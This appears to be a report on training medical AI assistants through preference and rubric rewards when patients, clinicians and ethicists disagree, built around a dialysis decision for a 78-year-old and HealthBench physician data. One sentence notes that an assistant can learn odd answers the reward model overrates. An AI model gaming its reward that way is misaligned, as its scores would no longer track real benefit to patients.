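# Aligning medical AI assistants when patients, clinicians and ethicists disagree

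## How medical assistants learn what counts as good advice

A medical AI assistant is a language model that gives health advice to patients or decision support to clinicians. Some are general chatbots that people ask about their health, and others are products that companies sell to doctors and hospitals. According to figures from early 2026 cited in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT health questions, and over 5% of all messages to it were about health. The paper also cites a survey of more than 1,000 physicians, in which 45% used OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from the medical literature, while 15.6% used ChatGPT, 5% Abridge and 3% Claude.

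Many health questions have an answer that any competent doctor would accept. For others, the answer depends on how much someone minds a side effect, a hospital stay or an earlier death, and patients, clinicians and ethicists often disagree about that. An assistant gets both kinds of question, and the usual training method does not distinguish between them.

### From judgments to a score

A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) explains that the resulting model writes fluently but may be neither useful nor harmless. Developers then fine-tune it, first by training it to imitate example answers written by people, and then through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns raters' comparisons of answers into a training signal.

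Suppose a 78-year-old with kidney failure asks whether she should start dialysis, and the assistant drafts two answers. Answer A explains dialysis and encourages her to prepare for it. Answer B gives equal room to care without dialysis and asks what she wants from the time she has. A rater reads both and picks one. Developers collect thousands of such picks, on all sorts of questions, and fit a reward model to them: a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, r. The usual link between the numbers and the picks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

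P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater picks A. The chance rises to 73% if A leads by 1 point and 88% if A leads by 2. The formula can also be used to estimate the gap in scores from raters' choices. If 80 raters out of 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(80/20), or about 1.4.

Developers fit the model by minimising a total penalty. Each of the raters' picks adds −ln(p) to the total, where p is the probability that the formula gave to that pick. A pick given a probability of 73% adds 0.31, and one given 27% adds 1.31. Developers reduce the total by repeatedly making small adjustments to the model's parameters.

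Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score therefore places an answer on a scale of raters' preference and does not measure how much good the answer does. The score r depends only on the question and the answer, not on who is rating. If a nephrologist (a kidney doctor) picks A and a retired teacher who has been through dialysis picks B, both choices affect the same two scores, and the fit treats their disagreement as chance, just as it would a slip of the finger. The result is a pooled reward, a single score per answer learned from everyone's judgments.

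In the last step the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, so that the assistant learns to raise

r(answer) − β · ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer)).

Here π is the probability that the assistant now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the assistant tends to learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates because no rater saw anything like them.

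A small group of people can provide such a signal. Yu and colleagues report that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, relied on about 40 contractors, whom the company had screened partly for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. Their work had a large effect, though this was again measured by raters' preferences. InstructGPT has 1.3 billion parameters, and raters preferred its output to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

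A newer method replaces the overall pick with a written list of criteria. For the dialysis question, the list might give 5 points for mentioning care without dialysis, 4 for asking what matters to the patient, and minus 8 for describing dialysis as a cure. A grader, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the points for the criteria that were met are added to give the score. This is called a rubric reward. HealthBench, a test of health answers that physicians helped to write, scores answers this way. Developers can see what earns points, which they cannot do with a fitted reward model. But somebody has to choose the criteria and their points, and so must still decide whether "recommends preparing for dialysis" should earn points for this patient.

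### Where values enter

Value judgments shaped medical tools before language models did. Yu and colleagues give the example of the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which doctors calculate from a blood test using a simple regression equation to judge how well the kidneys filter. Value judgments first affected the eGFR through the data, since most of the original participants were Black or White and nobody knew how well the equation worked for other groups. They affected it again when its makers chose to optimise for accuracy, and when doctors set the thresholds at which a patient qualifies for a transplant or must stop a drug. Until 2021, guidelines also recommended adjusting the result for race. That improved accuracy, but major hospitals began to object in 2020 that it could delay Black patients' access to transplants and that it treated race as biology. A national task force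 then recommended a new equation without race to balance accuracy against equity, a trade-off that no measurement could have settled.

People shape what a language model treats as good advice at several stages. Developers choose and filter the text it learns from, contractors write example answers, and raters rank the model's answers. Users then steer the finished model with instructions. Yu and colleagues show the role of these instructions with a 14-year-old boy whose height has stayed at the 10th percentile. He has no known genetic cause for it, and his growth hormone result is slightly below some experts' cut-off. The researchers asked GPT-4 three times whether he should have hormone injections, telling it to answer once each as the treating physician, the insurance company and the parents. Without such an instruction, the model gives its default answer, which comes from its training.

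They contrast him with a boy of 8 who is far shorter for his age, makes almost no growth hormone and has a mutation that explains why. Treating the younger boy is uncontroversial. For the older one, experts disagree partly about the diagnostic threshold, but at least as much about whether a possible 2 cm is worth two years of daily injections and a small risk of harm. The boy may think it is even if his doctor doesn't. Such a decision is called preference-sensitive because the options are all medically reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient values. Decision analysts, who brought their methods into medicine in the 1950s, distinguish the probability of an outcome from its utility, which is how much it is worth to a particular person. A doctor's training helps her a great deal in judging how likely an outcome is, but gives her no special authority on how much it is worth to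 the patient.

### How medical ethics handles a conflict

Most clinicians learn a framework for such conflicts called principlism, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. It has four principles. Autonomy means respecting the decisions of a person who is able to make them. Beneficence means doing the patient good, and nonmaleficence means not doing harm. Justice means distributing care and its costs fairly. The framework does not rank these principles, and clinicians must follow each one unless another outweighs it in the case at hand.

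Critics object that the four principles do not settle disagreements, since two careful people can apply all four to the same facts and reach different conclusions. Defenders answer that a fixed ranking of the principles would give bad results in some cases, so people have to use judgment. Both points seem right, but the critics' point matters for training an assistant because telling raters or a model to follow the four principles does not determine which answer they should prefer.

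When people in a hospital cannot resolve a conflict of this kind, the patient, the family or a member of staff can ask for an ethics consultation. A consultant, a small team or a committee reviews the case and talks to the people involved to try to work out what they actually disagree about. Sometimes someone has misunderstood the prognosis, and explaining it resolves the conflict. Otherwise, the consultants set out which options are ethically acceptable and often recommend one. Their recommendation is usually advice, and the patient, or whoever speaks for her, and the clinicians make the decision.

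### A 78-year-old with kidney failure

Suppose a 78-year-old woman who lives in her own home has failing kidneys, heart failure and diabetes. Her doctors have ruled out a transplant. She understands what they tell her and can decide for herself. One option is dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, usually in three sessions a week of about four hours each at a dialysis centre. The other is conservative care, which means treatment without dialysis.

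The review *Personalized Hemodialysis Approaches in Frail Older Individuals* describes conservative care, which is easy to mistake for giving up, as active management of kidney disease. It includes treatment for anaemia and bone disorders, changes of diet, symptom relief and end-of-life planning. Wong, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *ASN Kidney Health Guidance on Conservative Management in People with Kidney Failure*, define it as support that continues until death. Al-Muhaiteeb (2025), in *Conservative Kidney Management in Elderly Patients Not Receiving Dialysis*, notes that the 2024 guidelines of KDIGO, an international body that sets standards for kidney care, call it a reasonable option for patients who do not want dialysis or a transplant.

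Dialysis generally lengthens life for patients with kidney failure, but the gain shrinks or disappears in people who are 80 or over, frail, or ill in several other ways. She is close to 80 and has several other illnesses. *Dialysis versus conservative kidney management in older adults* lists a British study of 250 people aged 75 and over, in which the survival advantage from dialysis was about five months for patients with many other illnesses. Figures like this come from comparing people who chose different treatments, and the groups already differed before treatment. Jongejan, van Buren and colleagues (2026), in *Survival of Older Adults Choosing Dialysis or Conservative Kidney Management*, point out that most such studies did not separate patients who could have had dialysis and declined it from patients who were poor candidates anyway. Including the second group probably makes conservative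 care look worse than it would be for someone who could have either treatment.

The evidence on time in hospital is clearer. *Long-term Outcomes Among Patients With Advanced Kidney Disease Who Forgo Maintenance Dialysis* summarises earlier reviews, which found that patients on conservative care spend less time in hospital and die there less often. Healio's *Dialysis offers small survival advantage vs supportive care for patients with ESKD* (2024) reports that an American team used the records of 20,440 adults, with a mean age of 77.9, to emulate a trial. Patients who started dialysis once their eGFR fell below 12, instead of waiting, lived roughly one week longer but spent two more weeks in hospitals or care facilities, not counting the time on dialysis itself (Stanford Medicine, 2024). Patients who wait can still start dialysis later, so the difference in survival between having dialysis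 and never having it is probably larger than a week.

Nobody had reported a randomised comparison of preparing for dialysis and conservative care until November 2026, when results came out from Prepare for Kidney Care, a British trial. *Dialysis or conservative kidney management for kidney failure* (International Society of Nephrology, 2026) reports that the trial followed 445 participants at 31 kidney units for an average of 4.5 years. Its protocol, *Preparing for responsive management versus preparing for renal dialysis*, admitted people with an eGFR below 15 who were at least 80, or who were 65 to 79 and either frail or living with several illnesses. The woman of 78 would have qualified. *У пожилых с почечной недостаточностью подготовка к диализу и уход без диализа* (Хусаинов, 2026), a Russian summary of the trial's press materials, reports that neither approach did better on length and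 quality of life taken together.

According to the same summary, only 28% of those who prepared for dialysis ever started it, which is the most important detail for interpreting the result. In both groups, people more often died of something else before dialysis became unavoidable. The trial therefore compared two plans, and provides much less evidence about what dialysis does for a patient who comes to need it. The British health service may also provide better conservative care than patients would get elsewhere. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Konservative Therapie bei Hochbetagten mit Nierenversagen oft gleichwertig* (2026) states the finding with about the right strength when it concludes that going without dialysis need not mean a worse life or an earlier death.

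Raters who compared answers about dialysis before November 2026 did not have the trial's result, so a reward model fitted to their choices reflects their older beliefs. Yu and colleagues discuss this kind of problem as dataset shift, and note that both a society's medicine and its values can change. They recommend regular retraining and monitoring.

Older patients also disagree among themselves. *A choice experiment of older patients' preferences for kidney failure treatments* found three groups with diverging preferences about survival, what they would still be able to do, and where they received care. Participants favoured better odds of survival only if they kept their abilities and could accept the place and frequency of treatment. Wording also affects patients' views. Manjula Tamura, the nephrologist who was senior author of the American records study, said in a press release quoted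 by HCPLive (2024) that clinicians often present dialysis as a "choice between life and death". Patients who hear it described this way tend to overestimate its benefits.

The 78-year-old woman wants conservative care instead of dialysis. She has already spent long periods in hospital with heart problems, and she would accept fewer months if she could have them at home. Her nephrologist recommends preparing for dialysis now because he thinks it could give her some extra time, and he has seen patients put it off and then start in an emergency. Her daughter asks for a three-month trial of dialysis, followed by a new decision, because her mother decided in a bad week and might feel differently once the itching and nausea ease. The hospital's ethicist would not recommend any treatment yet. The patient has twice mentioned not wanting to be a burden, and the ethicist wants someone to talk to her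 alone to find out whether she is refusing dialysis for her own sake or to protect her daughter.

All four could accept the same evidence and still give these answers, and each answer is compatible with principlism. The nephrologist relies on beneficence. The patient and the ethicist both appeal to autonomy, but the ethicist would make the patient wait.

The four people are then shown answers A and B from the earlier example, and each picks one. The nephrologist picks A. The daughter also picks A because it keeps dialysis open, although she wants a trial and he wants a commitment. The patient picks B because it treats staying at home as a real option, and the ethicist picks B because it starts with a question. The training data now contain two picks for each answer, which pull the two scores together, but none of the reasons. A reward that stores one number per answer can average the four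 judgments, or it can reflect one person's judgment and ignore the rest. Its designers can also make the score depend on whose values the answer is meant to serve.

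## Telling value disagreement from error and missing information

The patient, her daughter, the nephrologist and the ethicist split two against two over answers A and B. How the reward should reflect this split depends on its cause. If the daughter has a fact wrong, someone should correct it, and if the raters imagined different patients, someone should complete the case description. Neither problem is a reason to train the assistant to serve two sets of values. The first step in building the reward is therefore to sort the disagreements by cause.

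### Four sources of disagreement

A disagreement comes from factual error when at least one person believes something that the evidence contradicts. Suppose the daughter picks A because she thinks her mother would die within weeks without dialysis. Interview studies cited by Jongejan and colleagues found that patients often associate conservative care with imminent death. In their own study of a Dutch hospital, patients who chose conservative care even though their nephrologist thought them suitable for dialysis lived for a median of 32 months after deciding. Those who chose dialysis lived for a median of 53 months, but they were seven years younger on average, so the gap probably overstates what dialysis would add. Someone who picks B because they believe dialysis never lengthens life would also be going beyond the evidence. Hole (2025), in *BMJ Open*, cites a review of older patients in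 which survival was almost equal after one year (73% with dialysis, 71% without) but higher with dialysis after two (62% and 44%).

Missing information causes disagreement when raters fill a gap with different assumptions. The question put to the assistant gives only the woman's age, 78, and her diagnosis, kidney failure. One rater may picture someone fit, and another someone frail who has spent half the year in hospital. They pick different answers, though they would agree if they pictured the same woman.

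Rater inconsistency means that a person judges the same material differently at different times without having learned or reconsidered anything. The nephrologist might pick A the day after one of his patients started dialysis in an emergency, and B a week later.

People can also agree on the facts and judge consistently but weigh values differently. The patient would give up some months of life to spend less time in hospital, but her nephrologist would advise against it. Patients also weigh values differently from one another, as the three groups in *A choice experiment of older patients' preferences for kidney failure treatments* did.

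Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn a similar division into a statistical model. The label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t depends on

μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i and σ_ijt.

Here μ_j is the shared reading of the item, and δ_ij is the rater's lasting departure from it. β_j is how hard the item is for everyone, ρ_i is a habit the rater brings to every item, such as strictness, and σ_ijt is whatever affected the rater on that occasion, such as tiredness. δ captures differences in values, but it also captures false beliefs that the rater holds consistently. The model can therefore show that two raters reliably differ, but not that both are reasonable.

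Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other and written down their reasons. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, under blinded conditions. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors depended mostly on the item (a standard deviation of 0.74 between items on the model's scale, against 0.30 between annotators). Errors depended almost entirely on the annotator (1.19, against 0.05 between items) when the researchers counted only labels that the annotator later rejected. Four annotators are too few for a precise estimate, but many of the apparent errors on difficult items seem to have been answers that the annotators stood by.

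### A test in five questions

Designers can sort a disagreement by asking these questions in order:

1. Would agreed facts settle it? Give the raters the same summary of the evidence and let them judge again.
2. Would one more question settle it? Ask the raters what else they want to know about the patient, add the answer and repeat the judgment.
3. Would the same rater repeat the judgment? Show the completed case again some weeks later.
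4. Are both options inside the acceptable range, meaning the options that evidence, law and professional standards all permit in this case?
5. Does the difference survive discussion? Let the raters hear each other's reasons and judge once more.

Disagreement that remains after ruling out missing information and error is legitimate, and it persists because informed, competent people weigh values differently. Checking for missing information comes before checking for error, because a rater who changes his answer to a vague case may have imagined a different patient the second time. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about who should get a donated kidney, identifies this as one source of inconsistent decisions.

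In the running case, the nephrologist would first read the results of Prepare for Kidney Care, in which neither plan did better. If he had expected preparation for dialysis to do better, he may change his pick, which would suggest that the disagreement was factual. He may also keep his pick because he wants the patient to have dialysis available. The ethicist then asks the patient in private whether she is refusing for her daughter's sake. Her answer will need interpretation, because sparing her family may be among the things she cares about most.

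The daughter thinks her mother decided in a bad week, so someone should ask the patient again once the itching and nausea have eased. The patient will probably make the same choice. In the Dutch hospital, 34 of the 263 patients who had chosen dialysis later switched to conservative care, while only 3 of the 259 who had chosen conservative care switched to dialysis, although many of those 259 died before they had much time to reconsider. Patients who decided against dialysis after first choosing it often did so because they had become weaker or developed another illness. Because their situation had changed, such reversals are not evidence that the patients were unreliable.

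Both options are acceptable for her. If she and the nephrologist still disagree after hearing each other out, they differ in how they weigh some possible extra months against time at home.

People fairly often judge the same case differently when they see it again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and showed them six of the comparisons twice in each session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and did so more often when a comparison involved more trade-offs. Some changes can come from further thought rather than noise. One person in the interview study had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but began to use it as a sign of quality of life after the transplant while thinking through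 a comparison. If designers averaged these two views, they would lose the more considered one.

Asking raters for their reasons helps rule out misreading. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset in which three people labelled each social media post, for example as hateful or merely offensive, and highlighted the words behind their choice. Pairs who chose different labels overlapped in their highlighting about as much as pairs who agreed (0.59 and 0.57, where 1 means identical). Most of them had noticed the same words but judged them differently. Raters of medical answers could likewise mark the sentence and the fact about the patient that led to their choice.

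General preference data suggest that outright mistakes cause a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public datasets of ranked answers, which found disagreement in over 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those to pure annotation error. The rest includes ambiguous tasks, so not all of it is legitimate disagreement in the sense used here. Many older statistical methods measure a rater's competence by agreement with the consensus, so a minority with a consistent view looks careless. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for filtering out mistakes while keeping systematic differences between groups.

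### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench shows how far existing medical data can separate these sources of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 HealthBench judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation and a model's reply, then marked whether the reply met a single criterion. The judgments covered 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion, 94% of which had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations. Pairs marking at random with the same overall pass rate of 77% would have disagreed about 35% of the time.

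Borgohain and Mariathas then divided up the variance of the marks, which measures how much they differ from their average. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% and the identity of the criterion for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%, called the residual. These percentages include differences between cases on which both physicians agreed, so they are not shares of the disagreement. When they modelled disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

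The figure of 2.4% means that few physicians are consistently stricter or more lenient than the others, but they could still have different values. A doctor who cares more than her colleagues about prolonging life would rate some replies higher than they do and others lower, and her average could match theirs.

Very little predicted which cases would divide the physicians. No two of the 26 specialties differed reliably, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Classifiers that used the full text did no better than guessing. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria with more evaluative wording, but a model that included wording and length explained only about 1% of the disagreement. They mostly agreed on clearly good or bad replies and split on borderline ones, partly because a pass rate near 50% mathematically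 leaves more room for disagreement.

Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Irreducible only: the medicine is ambiguous | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
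| Reducible: missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The disagreement rate was 28% for prompts with reducible uncertainty and about 13% for prompts with none, an odds ratio of 2.55. This is a good reason to look for missing information early. But the tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing information in every prompt would probably leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

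The ratio of 1.01 doesn't show that values seldom divide physicians. When the evidence doesn't show which of two treatments works better, two doctors can still agree that the reply should say so. But a preference-sensitive decision may involve no medical ambiguity, because the outcomes are well known and people differ only in which they want.

### Noise and values in the residual

Part of the residual reflects agreement between physicians, because the statistical model has no term for the reply. If both physicians think one reply meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the replies adds to the residual. The disagreement rate implies a variance of about 0.11 within cases, and the residual is 0.148, so these agreed differences make up roughly a quarter of it. The rest combines misreadings and momentary lapses with each physician's lasting views about particular kinds of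 case, where a difference in values would show up. Borgohain and Mariathas follow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in calling the case-specific part "pattern noise", which is unhelpful here because the term covers a doctor's considered priorities as well as her quirks.

To separate lasting views from lapses, researchers would need the same physician to judge the same case twice, which nobody did in HealthBench. In pathology, doctors who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas borrow this figure and suggest that such lapses could make up 20% to 40% of the residual.

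The share could be higher still. Suppose two physicians have identical views and each departs from them at random 13% of the time. They will disagree in 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 23%, of cases, as often as the physicians in HealthBench did. A rate of 13% is well within the range that Keswani and colleagues found, although their participants were laypeople doing a different task. There is little data from medicine to settle the matter. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* reviewed 14 studies from a search that returned 2,082 results, and none of the 14 discussed the concept of noise directly.

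One result does hint that some differences between physicians are stable. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician a separate standard for each criterion, the share of variance attributed to the criterion fell by half. Physicians' own standards for particular criteria may account for around 8% of the variance, more than their general strictness does. These standards could reflect values or just different readings of a vague criterion. Since every grader was a physician, we cannot tell from the data where patients or ethicists would differ from them. Studies that ask physicians about ethical dilemmas provide more direct evidence about values.

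### Hard cases

Suppose the daughter asks for a herbal cleanse that she has read will restore her mother's kidneys. Telling her the facts should settle this, and if she still wants the cleanse, it remains outside the acceptable range as a treatment for kidney failure. A request for dialysis is harder to settle when the doctor puts the chance of benefit at 2%. He may call the treatment ineffective, but he means that a 2% chance isn't worth the burden, and the patient may think it is. A 2015 policy statement by the American Thoracic Society and four other professional societies separates the two situations. It reserves "futile" for treatment that cannot achieve its physiological goal, and uses "potentially inappropriate" for treatment that has some chance of working but that clinicians think they have ethical grounds to withhold.

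A discriminatory preference can pass almost the whole test. A rater might pick B because he thinks a woman of 78 should not take up a place on a dialysis machine. He knows the facts, gives the same answer every time and doesn't change his mind in discussion. The patient picks B too, so their answers look the same in the training data. Keswani and colleagues described their hypothetical patients partly by obesity, past violent crimes and the hours they could work after a transplant, because people consider these features morally relevant. A reward model fitted to choices like these would learn whatever weight the raters gave each feature.

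This patient has asked what would be best for her, and in the World Medical Association's Declaration of Geneva, doctors pledge not to let age interfere with their duty to a patient. Whether a health system may ration care by age is a serious but separate question. The rater chose an acceptable option for an unacceptable reason, so designers need to check raters' reasons as well as the options they choose.

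A patient may also refuse treatment because of a false belief. Suppose the woman rejects dialysis because she thinks nobody can stop once they have started. Patients can stop, and someone should tell her. Until she has judged again with that information, her pick of B is poor evidence of what she values. She may still refuse, and if she is able to decide for herself, clinicians generally have to respect that even if her reason is bad. But her right to refuse doesn't make her pick good training data. An assistant that learned from it might fail to correct the next patient's mistake.

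### Why some disagreement is legitimate

The test assumes that some disagreements will remain even when nobody has made a mistake. The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for this in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He held that people living under free institutions will arrive at different religious, philosophical and moral views, many of them reasonable, which he called "the fact of reasonable pluralism". Reasonable people, in his sense, are willing to cooperate with others on fair terms and accept the "burdens of judgment", the causes of disagreement among people who reason carefully and in good faith.

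Rawls listed six reasons why reasonable people disagree. Evidence can be conflicting and complex. People who agree on which considerations matter may still give them different weights. Concepts are vague, so hard cases require interpretation. A person's life experience affects how she assesses evidence and weighs values. Different kinds of moral considerations often support each side of a question. No society has room for every value, so it must choose among them. In the dialysis case, experience clearly contributes to the disagreement, since the nephrologist has seen emergency starts go badly and the patient has spent long periods in hospital.

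This does not mean that all views are equally good. A person can believe her own view is true and still recognise that others have reached a different one without being ignorant or careless. That is a reason not to train an assistant to press one contested view on all its users. This reason is weaker than Rawls's, because he was concerned with political power and an assistant cannot force anyone to follow its advice, although it advises a very large number of people.

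Evidence that is hard to interpret also complicates the test. Two nephrologists may both read Prepare for Kidney Care carefully and disagree about what it implies for this patient, because so few of those who prepared for dialysis ever started it. Designers should not mark either reading as an error, and the assistant should report that experts differ.

### Who draws the acceptable range

A critic may object that whoever draws the acceptable range has already chosen the values, and much of this objection is right. Evidence can show that a treatment adds two weeks of life on average, but not whether two weeks are enough to make it worth offering. Laws and professional standards contain earlier value judgments, mostly by legislators and doctors. Practice also varies from place to place. Half of the patients in the Dutch hospital chose conservative care, while Jongejan and colleagues report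 that the share in other recent studies ranged from 7% to 40%. The patients differed, but their doctors probably also differed in how willing they were to present conservative care as a serious option. If designers had relied on nephrologists who hardly ever offer it, they might have recorded every choice of B as a mistake. Rawls faces a similar complaint, since so much in his theory depends on who counts as reasonable.

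The objection applies at least as strongly to the alternatives. A pooled reward with no stated range leaves the choice of values to whoever happened to be a rater. Designers also decide less when they set a range that keeps two or three options open than when they use a reward that favours one. Some exclusions depend on contested values much more than others. Designers can exclude the herbal cleanse just by aiming to treat kidney failure and noting the lack of evidence that the cleanse does so. But excluding the reasoning of the rater who would deny a machine to a 78-year-old requires a moral commitment to the equal standing of patients, which designers should defend as such instead of presenting it as a finding.

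Whoever sets the range of acceptable options can make it easier to challenge by publishing each exclusion with a date and a reason, and by keeping the excluded judgments for others to inspect. An option should not be excluded only because most doctors would weigh the outcomes differently. Under that rule, conservative care would count as acceptable for this patient even at a hospital where most nephrologists advised against it.

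## How far ethicists and ethics consultations differ

Drawing the acceptable range takes value judgments, which ethicists seem well suited to make. A developer might go further and pay ethicists to choose between answers A and B for the 78-year-old, then use their choice as the correct label for the reward model. That would make sense if ethicists who read the same case usually picked the same answer, or if their training made them better than other people at recognizing the right one. The evidence for either is weaker than one might expect, although ethicists do agree on a few points that matter a great deal in her case.

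### One case, several ethicists

The most direct test of how far ethics consultants differ is to give many of them the same cases and compare their recommendations. Researchers did this with 154 people at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, in a survey published in 1993 with a 77% response rate. Most respondents sat on ethics committees, and 62% were ethics consultants. They read seven short cases about a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who is awake at times but shows no awareness. The cases varied in what the family wanted and in what the patient had written in an advance directive, a document that records a person's wishes in case she can no longer express them.

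Respondents broadly agreed on one of the seven cases, in which the directive and the family both asked for life-prolonging treatment to stop and 93% recommended stopping all of it. Their recommendations for the other six varied considerably. The patient's wishes influenced the respondents, but none of them followed the directive every time. Their recommendations also depended on family wishes, legal constraints, concern about resources, and whether they would personally want life-prolonging treatment in that state. The influence of their personal preferences is awkward for anyone who hopes to get labels from ethicists, because a patient has no reason to want advice that depends on her consultant's own wishes about being kept alive.

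The survey is more than thirty years old, and the researchers built conflict into the cases, so one in seven is not an estimate of how often consultants agree in ordinary work. A bigger limitation for this report is that respondents said only what they would recommend. Their answers don't show whether two consultants who recommended different things would consider each other's choice acceptable or wrong.

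Researchers have seldom repeated the exercise. Fox, Daskal and Stocking (2007) published a follow-up, *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state*, and the other comparisons are small and use a single case. For *What is happening during case deliberations in clinical ethics committees?*, Pedersen, Akre and Førde (2009) watched nine Norwegian hospital committees discuss the same written case. The committees reached different conclusions, which seemed to depend on their members' interpretations, experience and knowledge. Some neglected important parts of the deliberation, and discussions tended to be more systematic when a committee followed a set procedure and used a blackboard. Better procedure would therefore probably have reduced the variation.

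Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, gave one case to an American physician and ethicist and to a Japanese physician and ethicist. The patient, a 92-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease, could no longer chew or swallow, kept removing her feeding tube and had left no statement of her wishes. Her doctor proposed a gastrostomy, a feeding tube through the abdominal wall. Her daughter-in-law, who had cared for her, wanted no more invasive treatment. A grandson in the United States would allow the tube if it kept her from starving.

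The American pair recommended comfort care only. The Japanese pair recommended that a nutrition team explore ways for the patient to eat by mouth, with a drip in the meantime. Neither pair endorsed the gastrostomy, so their positions were closer than feeding versus not feeding.

Their disagreement had several of the causes that the five-question test separates. They disagreed partly about facts. The Americans cited evidence that tube feeding does not prolong life at this stage, while the Japanese physician thought active feeding might give the patient two or three more years. The law also differed. The Americans wanted to reach the grandson because a blood relative would have stronger legal standing in their country, while the Japanese pair saw no legal barrier to relying on the daughter-in-law. The rest was a difference in values. The American physician thought it pointless to keep a severely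 demented person alive with a surgical tube, while his Japanese counterpart thought it socially important to keep her alive for as long as her family wished. Four people cannot represent two countries, but the case shows why a disagreement between experts should be sorted by cause before anyone calls it a disagreement about values.

### Where bioethicists agree and where they split

Opinion surveys are much larger, though they ask about general questions instead of cases. In *Bioethicists Today*, Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024) surveyed 824 American bioethicists, or 48% of the 1,713 people they had contacted according to Pierson's summary, *Survey* (2024). In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) compare these results with those of their own survey of 200 authors and editors from bioethics journals, who probably came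 from several countries.

| Statement | Agreed, of 824 US bioethicists | Agreed, of 200 journal authors and editors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients may refuse treatment that would benefit them | not asked in this form | 95% |
| Abortion is permissible | 87% | 77.5% |
| Selecting embryos to avoid somewhat painful conditions is permissible | 82% | – |
| Voluntary active euthanasia is permissible | – | 73.5% |
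| Clinicians may help patients end their own lives on request | 59% | – |
| Selecting embryos for traits such as eye colour is permissible | 22% | – |
| Paying people for organs is permissible | 15% | – |

The American survey did include a statement similar to the one in the top row, and it drew more consensus than any other item. Respondents held that a clinician may not give life-saving care to an adult who is able to decide and has refused it. Almost any panel of bioethicists would therefore agree that nobody may start dialysis on the 78-year-old against her will. This settles an important part of her case, but not whether she should refuse.

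Most of the questions in the table are about what is permissible, so the splits show that ethicists disagree about the limits of the acceptable range as well as the best option within it. When 59% of bioethicists accept medical help in dying and the rest do not, no panel can set that limit for everyone. Some of the limits are firm, though, because ethicists answered a few of the questions almost unanimously.

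On some questions, a panel's verdict would largely depend on who its members were. In the survey by Räsänen and colleagues, 10% of atheists disagreed that abortion is permissible, compared with 60.5% of theists. For voluntary euthanasia, the figures were 3.7% and 75%. In HealthBench, the identity of the physician explained very little of how a reply was marked, but the physicians were judging specific criteria, not questions on which religions have teachings.

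Bioethicists are also an unusual group. Stacey Kusterbeck of Relias Media, who interviewed Pierson, reported that 81% of the American respondents were white, 87% called themselves liberal to some degree and only 4.5% called themselves conservative. Pierson suggested that bioethicists' views may differ from the public's because years of reading and thinking changed their minds, or because the field attracts people who already held such views. Agreement among bioethicists is better evidence for a moral claim if the first explanation is right, but the survey doesn't show which one is.

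Bioethicists tended to give equal consideration to saving lives at any age, while the public tended to favour younger patients. In the running case, a panel of ethicists would therefore probably be more willing than a panel of laypeople to exclude the rater who would deny the patient dialysis because of her age.

In *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey* (2024), Toby Schonfeld, then president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), warned against reading too much into the survey, noting that it probably included too many academics. By one estimate, as many as 32,000 people do ethics work in American hospitals, and their views may be closer to the public's. Schonfeld also explained that the society does not turn majority opinions into official positions because members who wanted to challenge them would no longer have equal standing to do so. The same worry applies to a reward model,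 which would give a majority view much more reach than a professional society could.

Consultants also use different references. Turner, Brummett and Salter (2025), in *On What Grounds?*, asked 95 consultants and educators which references they used in their work. The respondents named 451, of which 315 were unique, with little overlap even on the same topic. Consultants who use different references may still give the same advice. Turner told Kusterbeck that ethicists often cited different textbooks for the same point about who should decide for a patient who cannot. But on potentially inappropriate treatment, two of the most popular references were professional statements that define the term differently, and a consultant could use them to support opposite recommendations.

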